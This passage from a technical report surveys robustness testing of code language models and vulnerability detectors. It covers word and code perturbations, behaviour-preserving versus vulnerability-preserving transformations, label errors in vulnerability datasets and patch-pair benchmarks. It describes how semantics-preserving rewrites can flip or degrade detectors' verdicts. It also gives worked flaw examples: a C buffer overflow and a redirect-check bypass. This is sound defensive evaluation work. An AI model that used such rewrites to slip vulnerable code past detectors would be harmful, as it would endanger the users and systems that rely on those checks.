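The six OpenAttack methods lowered Llama's score on MBPP by 40% to 46% when applied to task descriptions, whether they replaced words or characters. On HumanEval, the same methods lowered it by at most about 3%. Such different methods are unlikely to produce such similar losses on MBPP by chance. All six may have been affected by the same error in reinserting the altered descriptions into the prompt, or MBPP's descriptions may be unusually easy to damage.

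The two datasets contain no comments, so Liu and colleagues converted docstrings into comments and, in a separate test, inserted one irrelevant comment at a random place in each function. They report that the models were notably less robust to these changes than to the others, but two perturbations were too few for a test of statistical significance. Neither perturbation tested the effect of rewording an existing comment, as in the `read_name` example.

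*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much of the same team, tested whether fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, makes models more robust. The team applied nine language perturbations, three each for characters, words and sentences, to the English in about 30,000 training examples. They fine-tuned 33 versions of each of six base models, 198 in all, varying the type, share and amount of perturbed data.

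| HumanEval, average of six models | Clean | Perturbed | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on perturbed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean data accounts for most of the improvement. Training on perturbed data reduced the loss by another 4.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by one point. It didn't help every model. DeepSeek-Coder lost 15.2% after perturbed training, compared with 12.2% after clean training. The base models' sharp drop in performance may therefore have come less from typos and synonyms than from how an untuned model responds to any untidy prompt.

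The 2025 and 2026 results for CodeGen-2B-multi are hard to reconcile. The model solved about 14% of the clean HumanEval problems in both years. In 2025, none of the nine perturbations caused a relative drop of more than 9% in that score when applied separately. In 2026, a test set that mixed the same nine caused a relative drop of 67%. Mixing them shouldn't matter this much if each prompt gets only one. The perturbations had the same names in both studies, so the difference probably comes from their strength, their placement in the prompt, or the way a program cut off and scored the model's answers. Sharing a list of perturbations isn't enough to make results comparable, even within one research group.

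The same problem affects the wider field. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) reviews earlier work on code generation and finds that many researchers replace words with synonyms, but choose and insert them in slightly different ways. It also notes that the studies it reviews all report aggregate figures, such as an attack's success rate. As the dead-code results show, an aggregate can hide the one perturbation that accounts for most of the effect.

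### From parsing to proof

A change to executable code is behaviour-preserving if the program still does the same thing on every input for which its behaviour is defined. Testers can offer several levels of evidence for this, from weaker to stronger. The accidental change from `buf[64]` to `buf[46]` shows what each level can miss.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Does it expose `buf[46]`? |
|---|---|---|
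| The new code parses | The text follows the language's grammar | No |
| It compiles | The names have declarations and the types fit | No |
| It passes tests | It gives the expected results on inputs that somebody chose | Only if a test uses a length from 47 to 64 and the overrun has a visible effect |
| It agrees with the original on fuzzed inputs | The two versions match on a large number of generated inputs | Probably, with a sanitizer and plenty of short inputs |
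| A proof shows equivalence | The two versions match on every input with defined behaviour | Yes |

How quickly a fuzzer finds the fault depends on how it chooses inputs. Only 18 of the about 4.3 billion values that `n` can take on a typical machine expose the fault, so a fuzzer that picked lengths at random would hit one about once in 240 million attempts. A fuzzer that generates short byte strings and passes their true length would find the fault almost at once.

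The second level is also weaker in some languages than in others. A C compiler rejects an undeclared variable, while Python usually reports one only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a test suite that never runs that line will miss the renaming error.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) documents the third level carefully. It tests 14 transformations on three Python projects: SymPy for symbolic mathematics, sqlfluff for tidying database queries, and xarray for labelled arrays. The researchers applied one transformation at a time, everywhere it would fit, and then ran the project's whole test suite. All 42,971 tests across the three suites had the same outcome as before under every transformation. The paper says this isn't a proof of equivalence, because the tests cover only part of what the projects do.

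The same paper points out that program equivalence is transitive. If program A behaves like B, and B behaves like C, then A behaves like C, so a tester can apply several behaviour-preserving changes in a row. Similarity of meaning in ordinary text isn't transitive. In a chain of ten paraphrases, each can be close in meaning to the one before, yet the last can mean something different from the first. The guarantee for code holds only if each transformation preserves behaviour on every program it is applied to, including programs that earlier transformations have rewritten. Testing each transformation separately doesn't establish this.

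*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) addresses a newer problem, how to check automatically generated transformations. Before using the transformations to test security scanners, the researchers applied them to solutions to programming contests. These are complete programs that always give the same output for the same input, so a computer can compare their output before and after each transformation and reject bad ones with little effort. But contest solutions are tidier than most software with security flaws, so this check may miss transformations that fail only on constructs contest solutions never use.

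For some perturbations, the highest level is also easy to reach. If only comments, layout or local names have changed, a tester can compile both versions with the same settings, leave out the debugging information, and compare the machine code. If the machine code is identical, so is the behaviour. A difference is inconclusive. A compiler may translate two equivalent loops in different ways, but a difference can also reflect a real change in behaviour, as when a new blank line alters the output of a program that prints its own line numbers.

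### Why no program can check every pair

It would be convenient to have a tool that takes any two programs and always answers correctly whether they are equivalent. No such tool can exist. To see why, take any program `p` and any input `x`, and write two small functions:

```python
def q():
    p(x)        # might run forever
    return 0

def z():
    return 0
```

Assume that `p` prints nothing and can't crash, so the only question is whether it stops. If `p` stops on `x`, then `q` returns 0 and is equivalent to `z`. If `p` runs forever, `q` never returns and the two differ. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine, for any program and input, whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case.

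Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Equivalence to `z` is one such property. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, but far too many to check.

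The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives a definite result. It allows one that sometimes returns "don't know", which is usually good enough for a robustness suite because the tester can discard the doubtful cases. It also allows complete checks of small pieces of code. For example, a computer can confirm that `n > 64` and `!(n <= 64)` agree by trying all 4.3 billion values of `n`, which takes seconds.

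A proof can cover a kind of change rather than one pair of programs, which matters most for a catalogue of perturbations. For example, consistently renaming a local variable to a name that appears nowhere else in the program is safe in ordinary C, however complicated the rest of the code is. Once someone has proved this, a tool only has to check that the conditions hold each time. *CodeFort* (2024), which trains models on ReCode's perturbations, describes renaming as an infinite set of possible edits, one for each choice of variable and new name. A proof can cover all of these edits, which testing a sample of edited programs cannot do.

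The conditions under which a change preserves a program's behaviour are easy to overlook. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code that describes computer hardware, treats swapping the two sides of a Boolean "and" as a change that preserves the intended behaviour. In C, the same swap can change what a program does. The expression `p != NULL && p->len > 0` checks that a pointer isn't null before following it. With the two sides swapped, the program follows the pointer before checking it, and may crash.

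Loops have similar traps. One of ReCode's own examples removes a character from a string. With different variable names, its loop looks like this:

```python
for k in range(len(text)):
    if text[k] == letter:
        text = text[:k] + text[k + 1:]
        break
```

ReCode would turn this into a `while` loop with the condition `k < len(text)`. Python evaluates `range(len(text))` once, before the loop starts, but it checks the `while` condition on every pass, and the body makes `text` shorter. The two versions agree only because `break` ends the loop as soon as `text` gets shorter. Without `break`, removing "l" from "hello" would make the `for` version try to read a fifth letter from a four-letter string and crash, while the `while` version would stop before that. A tool that switches loops without checking whether the body changes the string's length will usually preserve the program's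 behavior, but not always.

### Hort and colleagues' check of published transformations

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, provide the best evidence of how often such tools go wrong. They found it incidentally, while testing whether a vulnerability detector would do better if it examined several rewritten versions of a function and combined the results. For this they needed transformations that other researchers had already published.

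Hort and colleagues found 28 publications with 94 transformations between them. Renaming variables was by far the most common, appearing in 25 of the 28. Code had been shared for 19 of the publications, and from these the team selected those that worked on C or C++ and offered more than one transformation. This left four collections: NatGen, CodeImitator, RoPGen and LimitsOfML4Vuln. Together they supplied 39 transformations that the team could implement.

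The team then applied each of the 39 transformations to functions from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open source projects, labeled as vulnerable or non-vulnerable. They read up to 20 of the rewritten functions for each transformation and rejected the transformation if it had changed what any of them did. They rejected 23 transformations this way.

They describe the following kinds of difficulty:

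- **Variables out of scope.** One transformation moved a variable's definition into the first of two `for` loops. The second loop used the same variable, which no longer existed there.
- **Unexpected language features.** Some Devign functions contain assembly code, which gives the processor instructions directly. RoPGen's renaming didn't take this into account.
- **A different unit of code.** Some transformations expected a whole file, for example to add imports or rearrange several functions. Devign supplies one function at a time, so the team couldn't use them.
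- **A different purpose.** CodeImitator disguises who wrote a program, and parts of it need a second file whose style it can copy.

Only the first two are errors in the rewritten code. The last two explain why some published transformations never reached the manual check. A compiler would have caught the out-of-scope variable. But functions in a dataset like Devign usually lack the type definitions and headers they need to compile, so testers who work with single functions often can't use even the second level of evidence.

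One bad function was enough to reject a transformation, so rejecting 23 of the 39 doesn't mean that 59% of the rewritten functions were wrong. It also doesn't show that the original studies were wrong, because many of the transformations came from work on other tasks and had never been applied to this dataset. None of NatGen's transformations passed. ReCode takes three of its syntax perturbations from NatGen but applies them to short Python problems instead of C, so the check is worth repeating on those problems.

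The 16 remaining transformations aren't certain to be correct either. If a transformation damages 10% of functions, a reader who checks 20 at random has about a 12% chance of seeing no damage. Finding no errors in 20 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the 16 applied to only a few functions in the test data, so the evidence for them is even weaker.

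Even with these 16, the two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed their verdicts in 49% of cases, about equally often in each direction. Both are small models fine-tuned on Devign, with accuracies of about 65% and 62% on the original functions. When Hort and colleagues took a majority vote over the rewritten versions, accuracy fell to between 48% and 51%. A detector that labelled every function safe would do slightly better, because 54% of the functions in Devign are labelled non-vulnerable. The combined verdicts were never more accurate than VulBERTa alone.

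If the team had kept the 23 faulty transformations, some of the flips would have been correct responses to a program that had changed, with no way to tell which. They conclude that the field would benefit from a shared collection of transformations for different languages and for both functions and files, with proofs that each one is correct.

### Readers' judgement and machine checks

No tool can check a perturbed request the way a compiler checks code, so people have to read it. ReCode used five annotators, and Liu and colleagues read 381 of their 38,692 altered prompts themselves. They found that ReCode's perturbations generally kept the meaning and that OpenAttack's sometimes didn't, but they gave no error rate. One OpenAttack method replaced the Latin letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen, so a reader may not notice the change.

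NLP perturbations are easy to apply to requests for code, but their validity needs a stricter check than it did for sentiment. A favourable film review stays favourable when several of its words change, whereas changing one small word in a specification can change the program it describes. In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues illustrate a valid perturbation with a HumanEval problem that asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the altered version, the function must check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold". Many readers would take this to mean every pair, which is a different program. The examples later in the prompt still show the intended meaning, but a model that followed the new sentence faithfully would fail the tests.

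If the original and rewritten functions give different results on any input with defined behaviour, the change was invalid, even if annotators thought otherwise. There is no such test for a reworded sentence, so people who disagree about whether its meaning has changed can only collect more opinions. Agreement on a million inputs doesn't prove that a change to code was valid, but test suite developers can publish the inputs they tried, and other people can add more.

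For security, though, the definition of a behaviour-preserving change is awkward because it can include a patch that fixes a vulnerability. Adding `n < 0` to `read_name` removes the vulnerability, but it makes a difference only on inputs with undefined behaviour, which an equivalence check ignores.

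## Whether a vulnerability survives a change to the code

Adding the missing check isn't the only behaviour-preserving edit that removes the flaw in `read_name`. MITRE's other fix, making `n` unsigned, does so too:

```c
void read_name(const char *src, unsigned int n)
```

The function still passes every test with ordinary lengths, but the check now catches −1. A tool that varies integer types could make this edit automatically. A detector that changed its answer to "not vulnerable" would be right, but a robustness test that still labeled the function vulnerable would count this as an error.

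A change is vulnerability-preserving if the same flaw is still present afterwards and an attacker can still reach it. A change can meet this condition without preserving the program's behaviour, and the other way round:

| Edit to `read_name` | Same behaviour wherever C defines it? | Flaw still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `n` to `len` | Yes | Yes |
| Make `n` unsigned | Yes | No |
| Raise the buffer size and the limit to 128 | No, it accepts longer names | Yes |
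| Accept only lengths from 0 to 32 | No, it rejects more names | No |

A change that preserves a program's behaviour can even add a vulnerability. Programs that handle passwords often overwrite them in memory after use. Deleting that step leaves the program's output the same, but the password stays in memory, where another flaw may expose it.

In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) treated the two conditions as separate requirements for an attack on a detector. The altered program must remain as useful as before and keep its vulnerability. They note that attacks on image or speech recognition have no equivalent. Later studies haven't always kept the two requirements apart. Hort and colleagues, for example, judged published transformations by whether they changed what a function did, and the unsigned version of `read_name` could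 pass that check.

### Undefined behaviour

The C standard defines what most operations must do, but it sets no requirements for some, such as writing past the end of an array. Programmers call this undefined behaviour. In practice, the outcome depends on the compiler, its settings and the arrangement of memory. A short overrun may silently overwrite a neighbouring variable or the function's return address. A copy as long as the one in `read_name` will usually crash the program, which is enough for an attacker who wants to take a server down.

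Compilers may also assume that undefined behaviour never happens. Suppose a programmer writes `if (n + 100 < n)` to catch a sum too large for a signed integer. C leaves that overflow undefined, so the compiler may treat the condition as always false and leave the check out of the compiled program, even though it remains in the source code.

An equivalence check ignores inputs with undefined behaviour, so a proof that the signed and unsigned versions of `read_name` are equivalent would not cover a length of −1. A tester can treat the memory error as part of the program's behaviour by running both versions under a sanitizer. With a length of −1, the signed version stops with an error and the unsigned one returns normally. This method only finds differences on inputs that somebody thought to try.

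Many flaws, such as SQL injection, don't involve undefined behaviour. Suppose a Python program builds a database query by joining the name a user types to a command, so that an attacker can type text that the database runs as a command. Python defines every step, so a rewrite that behaves identically on all inputs keeps the flaw. But ordinary tests can miss a rewrite that removes it, because if a tool replaced the query with a safe one that treats the text only as data, every test with a normal name would still pass.

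### What the callers can pass in

Whether `read_name` is vulnerable also depends on code outside it. Here are fragments of two programs that call it:

```c
/* program A: the length is one byte, from 0 to 255 */
uint8_t len = packet[0];
read_name(packet + 1, len);

/* program B: the length is a signed 32-bit number */
int32_t len = get_int32(packet);
read_name(packet + 4, len);
```

In program A, `n` cannot be negative, so the incomplete check does no harm unless somebody adds another caller. In program B, the sender of the packet can set `n` to −1. If a programmer changed `uint8_t` to `int8_t` in program A, bytes above 127 would become negative, and `read_name` would become vulnerable without any change to its own code.

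Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often this matters. They surveyed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues and found that 88% treated detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function. They then took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul). Two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking these functions against the patches and any CVE records. They judged 151 of the 300 to be vulnerable, and in all 151 cases they needed information from outside the function to establish this. Usually they needed to know how a called function behaved or what values callers could pass in.

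They also took 90 functions labeled "secure" and, for each one, tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

This standard is strict. Under it, nobody could call `read_name` vulnerable without seeing its callers, though a reviewer would still be right to ask for the missing check. Researchers in static analysis distinguish manifest bugs, which occur whatever the caller does, from latent bugs, which need a particular caller. A dataset could reasonably test detectors on latent bugs, but the labels in these three datasets come from fixes to whole programs, so the same latent bug can be labeled vulnerable or not depending on the program around it.

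Flips are still meaningful when context is missing. Renaming `n` adds no information about the callers, so a detector's answer shouldn't change, even if it was a guess. But without the context, a tester can't tell whether the original answer was right, and so can't measure whether it stayed right.

It is also unclear how detectors get high scores on these datasets when the context is missing. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector, and an accuracy of 63% on Devign, compared with 68%. It did badly on DiverseVul, with an F1 of 0.11 compared with 0.48. Published detectors could therefore do well on two of the three datasets by relying on word counts, though this doesn't prove that they do.

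### Wrong labels and duplicate functions

When a security fix changes a function, datasets of real code usually label the earlier version as vulnerable. If a programmer fixes an overflow by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, every caller has to change too, and so is also labelled vulnerable. Risse and colleagues attributed 48% of the wrong labels they found in BigVul to knock-on changes like this, 31% to unrelated edits such as tidying white space, and the remaining 21% to errors in identifying which commits were security fixes.

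In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) combined label checks for several datasets, some from their own reading and some from an earlier study. Their figures are lower than those of two other audits, including one in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* by Risse and Böhme (2023).

| Share of "vulnerable" labels that were right | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Risse and Böhme |
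|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | 68% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | – |

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues read 50 functions from each dataset and got 24% for Devign and 36% for VulnPatchPairs, even though VulnPatchPairs takes its vulnerable functions from Devign. But chance can't explain the gap between 24% and 68%. The auditors probably applied different standards. Ding and colleagues, for instance, didn't count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread across several functions.

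Even the higher estimates of label accuracy are a problem for robustness tests. If 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would seem to miss 61% of the functions labeled vulnerable. A test that started from the answers a detector got "correct" according to these labels would include many functions with no flaw to preserve.

Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, with stricter labelling rules. Under the first rule, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security fix changed. Under the second, it counts if the US National Vulnerability Database names the function in its description of the flaw, or names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. When the team checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were right. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others,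 from 755 projects. Its rules favour flaws fixed in one place, so it probably has relatively few that spread across functions.

The team also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, and 18.9% in CVEfixes, were exact copies of training functions. Copies inflate the clean score, and they can also make a model look more fragile than it is. A model that has memorised a function along with its label may fail after a renaming because the text no longer matches what it memorised. PrimeVul removes copies, even when they differ in spacing, and reserves the most recent fixes for testing. But the same public code may still have been in a large language model's general training data.

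Ding and colleagues found that StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul, but 18% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, a smaller share than in BigVul's. This would lower F1 even if nothing else differed, because false alarms more easily outnumber real finds when vulnerable functions are rarer.

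### Training on one change and testing on another

Developers who know which perturbations a test uses can train their model on them. Risse and Böhme examined whether this makes a detector robust in general or only against those particular changes. They used 11 transformations:

- **Renaming:** give the parameters random names, or rename the function.
- **Reordering:** change the order of the parameters, or move the body into a separate function.
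- **Inserting:** add code that never runs, a comment, white space, an extra function and a call to it, or code from the training set inside a comment.
- **Removing:** delete all comments.
- **Random:** apply one of the ten changes above, chosen at random for each function.

They call a transformation "semantic preserving" if the security label stays the same. In this report's terms, that is closer to vulnerability-preserving than to behaviour-preserving. For example, swapping the two parameters of `read_name` would break every existing call to it, but the function itself would still have the same flaw.

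They tested six detectors, all much smaller than current language models, on Devign and on VulDeePecker, a dataset that mixes real and artificial flaws. For each transformation, they trained detectors on the original code, on code with that transformation, and on code with each of the other transformations. The table gives the average difference from a detector trained and tested on original code.

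| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Changed | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Changed in the same way | Changed | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Changed in a different way | Changed | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training detectors on the same change used in the test recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training them on a different change made them slightly worse than no such training. Training on a random mixture of changes that excluded the one in the test helped a little but didn't restore the original accuracy. A detector can therefore do well on a published catalogue of changes because its developers trained it on that catalogue, and still fail on a harmless edit that the catalogue doesn't include.

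The averages are small because several of the changes had little effect. Changing white space lowered scores by less than one point on Devign, and deleting comments and renaming lowered them by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered scores by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and adding a function lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1.

### Why invariance tests need patched functions

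A tester also needs directional tests to catch a detector that always outputs "vulnerable". Real patches are a good source because they remove the flaw and often leave the rest of the function almost unchanged.

Risse and Böhme made VulnPatchPairs, which matches about 13,100 functions from Devign with their patched versions. Six detectors trained on Devign in the usual way averaged 65.7% accuracy on its normal test set and 43.4% on the pairs. Training on pairs instead raised accuracy on the pairs to 59.8% but lowered it to 55.9% on the normal test set.

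An accuracy below 50% is odd. If C is the share of pairs in which a detector gets both functions right and R the share in which it gets both wrong, then

```
accuracy = 1/2 + (C − R)/2
```

A detector that gives the same answer before and after every patch scores 50%, because it gets one function in each pair right and the other wrong. The average was 43.4%, so pairs with both answers wrong outnumbered pairs with both right by about 13 percentage points. The vulnerable functions came from Devign and the patched ones directly from the projects, so a difference in how the two sets were prepared may have contributed to the low score, although white space alone had little effect on these detectors.

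Label noise also limits the best possible score. If only 36% of the "vulnerable" functions in VulnPatchPairs are vulnerable, as Ding and colleagues found, a perfect detector would match both labels in 36% of pairs and one label in the other 64%, for an accuracy of 68%. The 59.8% accuracy reached after training on pairs looks less poor compared with that maximum.

PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether models defer to static analysers, takes its functions from these pairs, partly because each patch shows which code matters. Ding and colleagues score each pair by whether the model labels both versions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both not vulnerable, or reverses the two labels.

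Newer models often give both functions in a pair the same answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran seven models on 1,000 pairs from several sources. The table shows four of the models and, for comparison, two hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "not vulnerable" | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
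| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 has the same F1 as a detector that flags everything. It would also look robust in an invariance test on vulnerable functions, because it labels code vulnerable so often that its answers would rarely change. The share of correct pairs can mislead too, because a coin toss scores higher than three of these four models. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. A coin toss then scores zero, Qwen3-8B about 10 points, Claude Opus 4.8 about 16 and Grok 4.3 about 22.

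The models were given each function without its callers, which may explain some of their failures. Even without that context, a simple classifier that read the internal activations of open models ranked the vulnerable version above its patch in 78% of pairs of similar length. But the signal it used correlates with code that patches add, so it may have been detecting that patched functions contain more checks rather than which check was missing. All of these models now have stronger successors.

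Results on PrimeVul's pairs conflict. The seven models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested got 7% to 18% of the pairs right, and *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports 8% to 11% for several existing methods based on language models. But *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1, an older model. It also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro called both functions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs. The large gap between GPT-4.1's score and the others probably has more to do with how the researchers ran and scored the test than with the model's ability.

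A model may also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 real flaws and their patches, and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with faulty reasoning. In one function, a call to `strncpy` could read past the end of its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a different call and praised `strncpy` as good practice. If renaming identifiers left that verdict unchanged, an invariance test would count it as a success, even though the model had never found the flaw.

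### TrapEval

*The Semantic Trap* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TrapEval, which combines harmless changes with patched functions. TrapEval merges DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets that contain the same 24,758 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated functions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset.

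Models trained with unrelated functions reached 79% to 82% accuracy on test functions of the same kind. When the same models had to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, accuracy fell to between 56% and 57%, and they flagged 87% to 94% of the patched functions as vulnerable. About 56% of the functions in the dataset were vulnerable, so answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored about 56%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned which kinds of code tend to have flaws, such as code that copies memory, rather than what makes a particular piece of code unsafe.

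Training on the patched versions helped little, with accuracies of 54% to 59%. The data split may have made the task harder because it didn't keep each vulnerable function and its patch together. A model could be trained to label a function vulnerable and then be tested on the nearly identical patched version.

In a later experiment that did keep pairs together, the models did better when the patch changed more of the code. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 54% on the pairs whose two versions were most similar and 65% on those whose versions were least similar. The least similar group had only 246 functions, but the trend held broadly across all five models. The patch for `read_name` adds only one short condition, so that pair would be among the hard ones.

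For the invariance part, Huang and colleagues applied seven changes much like those of Risse and Böhme to the models trained with unrelated functions. Here is what happened to Qwen3-8B on out-of-bounds writes, the kind of flaw in `read_name`, when the test set contained patched functions:

| | Before the changes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions that it flagged | 96.4% | 83.9% |
| Patched functions that it flagged | 90.6% | 79.0% |
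| Accuracy | 52.4% | 52.1% |

The fall in the first row occurred because the model labelled functions "vulnerable" less often, whether or not they had a flaw. Huang and colleagues treat it as a severe loss of robustness, but the model's accuracy hardly changed because it could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions to begin with. Accuracy would have fallen 12 points on a test with only vulnerable functions and risen 12 points on one with only patched functions. The changes did reduce accuracy when the test combined vulnerable functions with unrelated ones instead of patched versions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on out-of-bounds reads, for example, fell from 77.9% to 73.6%.

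### Confirming that the flaw is still there

When a change affects only comments, layout or local names, comparing the machine code from before and after the change is enough to check that the flaw survives. C leaves the overflow undefined, but identical instructions on the same machine handle −1 the same way.

If the machine code differs, a tester can replay a proof-of-concept input on both versions under a sanitizer. If an input of −1 causes the same kind of error at the corresponding `memcpy`, the flaw has survived. The tester has to compare the two error reports because the change may have introduced another bug that crashes on the same input. If the new version doesn't crash, the change may have removed the flaw or only altered the input an attacker needs. Risse and colleagues point out that a triggering input can show that a vulnerability is present, but that in practice no one can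 be certain it is absent.

Replay also needs a program that builds and an input that triggers the flaw. Only 1,541 of the 5,705 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected have this kind of evidence, and 1,408 of those came from a collection of flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz found. Sanitizers can't detect flaws such as a missing permission check, which lets someone without permission read a file without causing a memory error.

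People can judge such cases, but slowly. Li and colleagues rewrote programs with Tigress, a tool designed to preserve behaviour, and marked each vulnerable line so they could find it afterwards. Experts then needed about 105 hours to check 200 rewritten programs, or roughly half an hour each. All 200 still had their original flaws, so the rewriting probably removes a flaw less than 1.5% of the time. Some of these transformations raised the share of flaws that one detector missed from 9.9% to 68.1%, and removed flaws can't explain much of that increase. Checking the dataset's roughly 43,700 rewritten vulnerable functions at the experts' pace would take more than 20,000 hours. Experts also disagree with each other, and the two researchers in the audit by Risse and colleagues initially labelled 18% of functions differently.

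A source-to-sink check automates part of this work. It follows data from where an attacker can supply it (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). In program B, the source is the length in the packet and the sink is `memcpy`. The check also has to work out which values can reach the sink, because valid lengths take the same path in the patched version. When `n` reaches `memcpy`, it can be anything from −2,147,483,648 to 64 in the original function, but only from 0 to 64 in the patched one.

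*LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a detector built on a related idea. It extracts a slice of the program, the statements connected with a possible flaw, and gives a language model only that slice, which filters out many irrelevant changes. A tester could compare slices from two versions of a program to see whether data from the same source still reaches the same sink past the same incomplete check. For the version of `read_name` with a helper function, the slice would have to include both functions. If the analysis lost track of the data at the call, it would wrongly show the flaw as gone, and the tester would discard a valid test case that the model might also have failed.

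## Judging whether code written or repaired by a model is secure

When a tester changes a function and gives it to a detector, the original security label still applies as long as the flaw survives. Code that a model writes or repairs has no such label, so an oracle has to judge every new program produced by each rewording of a request. The oracle's mistakes carry over into the robustness score. Rewording can also affect how often the oracle is wrong, so the score can change even when the code is no safer.

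### Ten programs, several scores

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for a function like `read_name`, which copies a name of up to 64 bytes. A static analyser scans each program. Functional tests then call the function with lengths of 10, 64 and 65, and a security test calls it with −1 under a sanitizer. These results are invented:

| Programs | What the code does | No analyser warning | Passes functional tests | Passes the −1 test |
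|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Checks both limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Checks both limits in an unusual way | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Forgets the minimum, in a form the analyser misses | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Forgets the minimum, in a form the analyser catches | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | Checks both limits but rejects names over 32 bytes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Does nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | Doesn't compile | Yes | No | No |

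The model scores 80% with the analyser, 60% with the functional tests, and 40% when a program must pass both. That 40% includes two vulnerable programs and leaves out a good one. Only three programs pass both the functional and security tests, for a score of 30%. The security tests alone give 60% because programs that don't work can still pass them. For example, a function that does nothing can't overrun a buffer.

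Suppose the tester rewords the request and only one program changes. The vulnerable program that the analyser had caught now does its copying in a helper function, where the analyser can't track the length, so the analyser misses the vulnerability. The analyser's score rises from 80% to 90%, and the score for the analyser and functional tests together rises from 40% to 50%. No program is safer, and the score from the two kinds of test is still 30%.

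The usual oracles differ in what they miss and what they cost:

| Oracle | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Flaws in a form that its rules don't cover, and code that doesn't work | Little per program, with no need for an expected answer |
| Security tests | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for | Somebody has to write and check tests for each task |
| Exploit input | Other inputs that reach the same flaw, and features that a patch has broken | A known flaw, an input that triggers it and a program that builds |
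| Human review | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | About half an hour per program, at the pace of the experts who checked Li and colleagues' rewritten code |
| Model judge | Depends on the model, which may also react to comments and style | A model call per program, plus human checks on a sample |

### What static analysers miss

Researchers who study secure code generation have mostly relied on CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, illustrate its limits with a website that redirects visitors to an address in a link. The site should send them only to its own domain, example.com, so it has to check the host name first. CodeQL has a rule for careless checks, and it catches this one:

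```python
host.endswith('example.com')    # also accepts attack-example.com
```

It misses a similar mistake when the domain is in a variable:

```python
DOMAIN = 'example.com'
DOMAIN in host                  # also accepts a.example.com.attack.com
```

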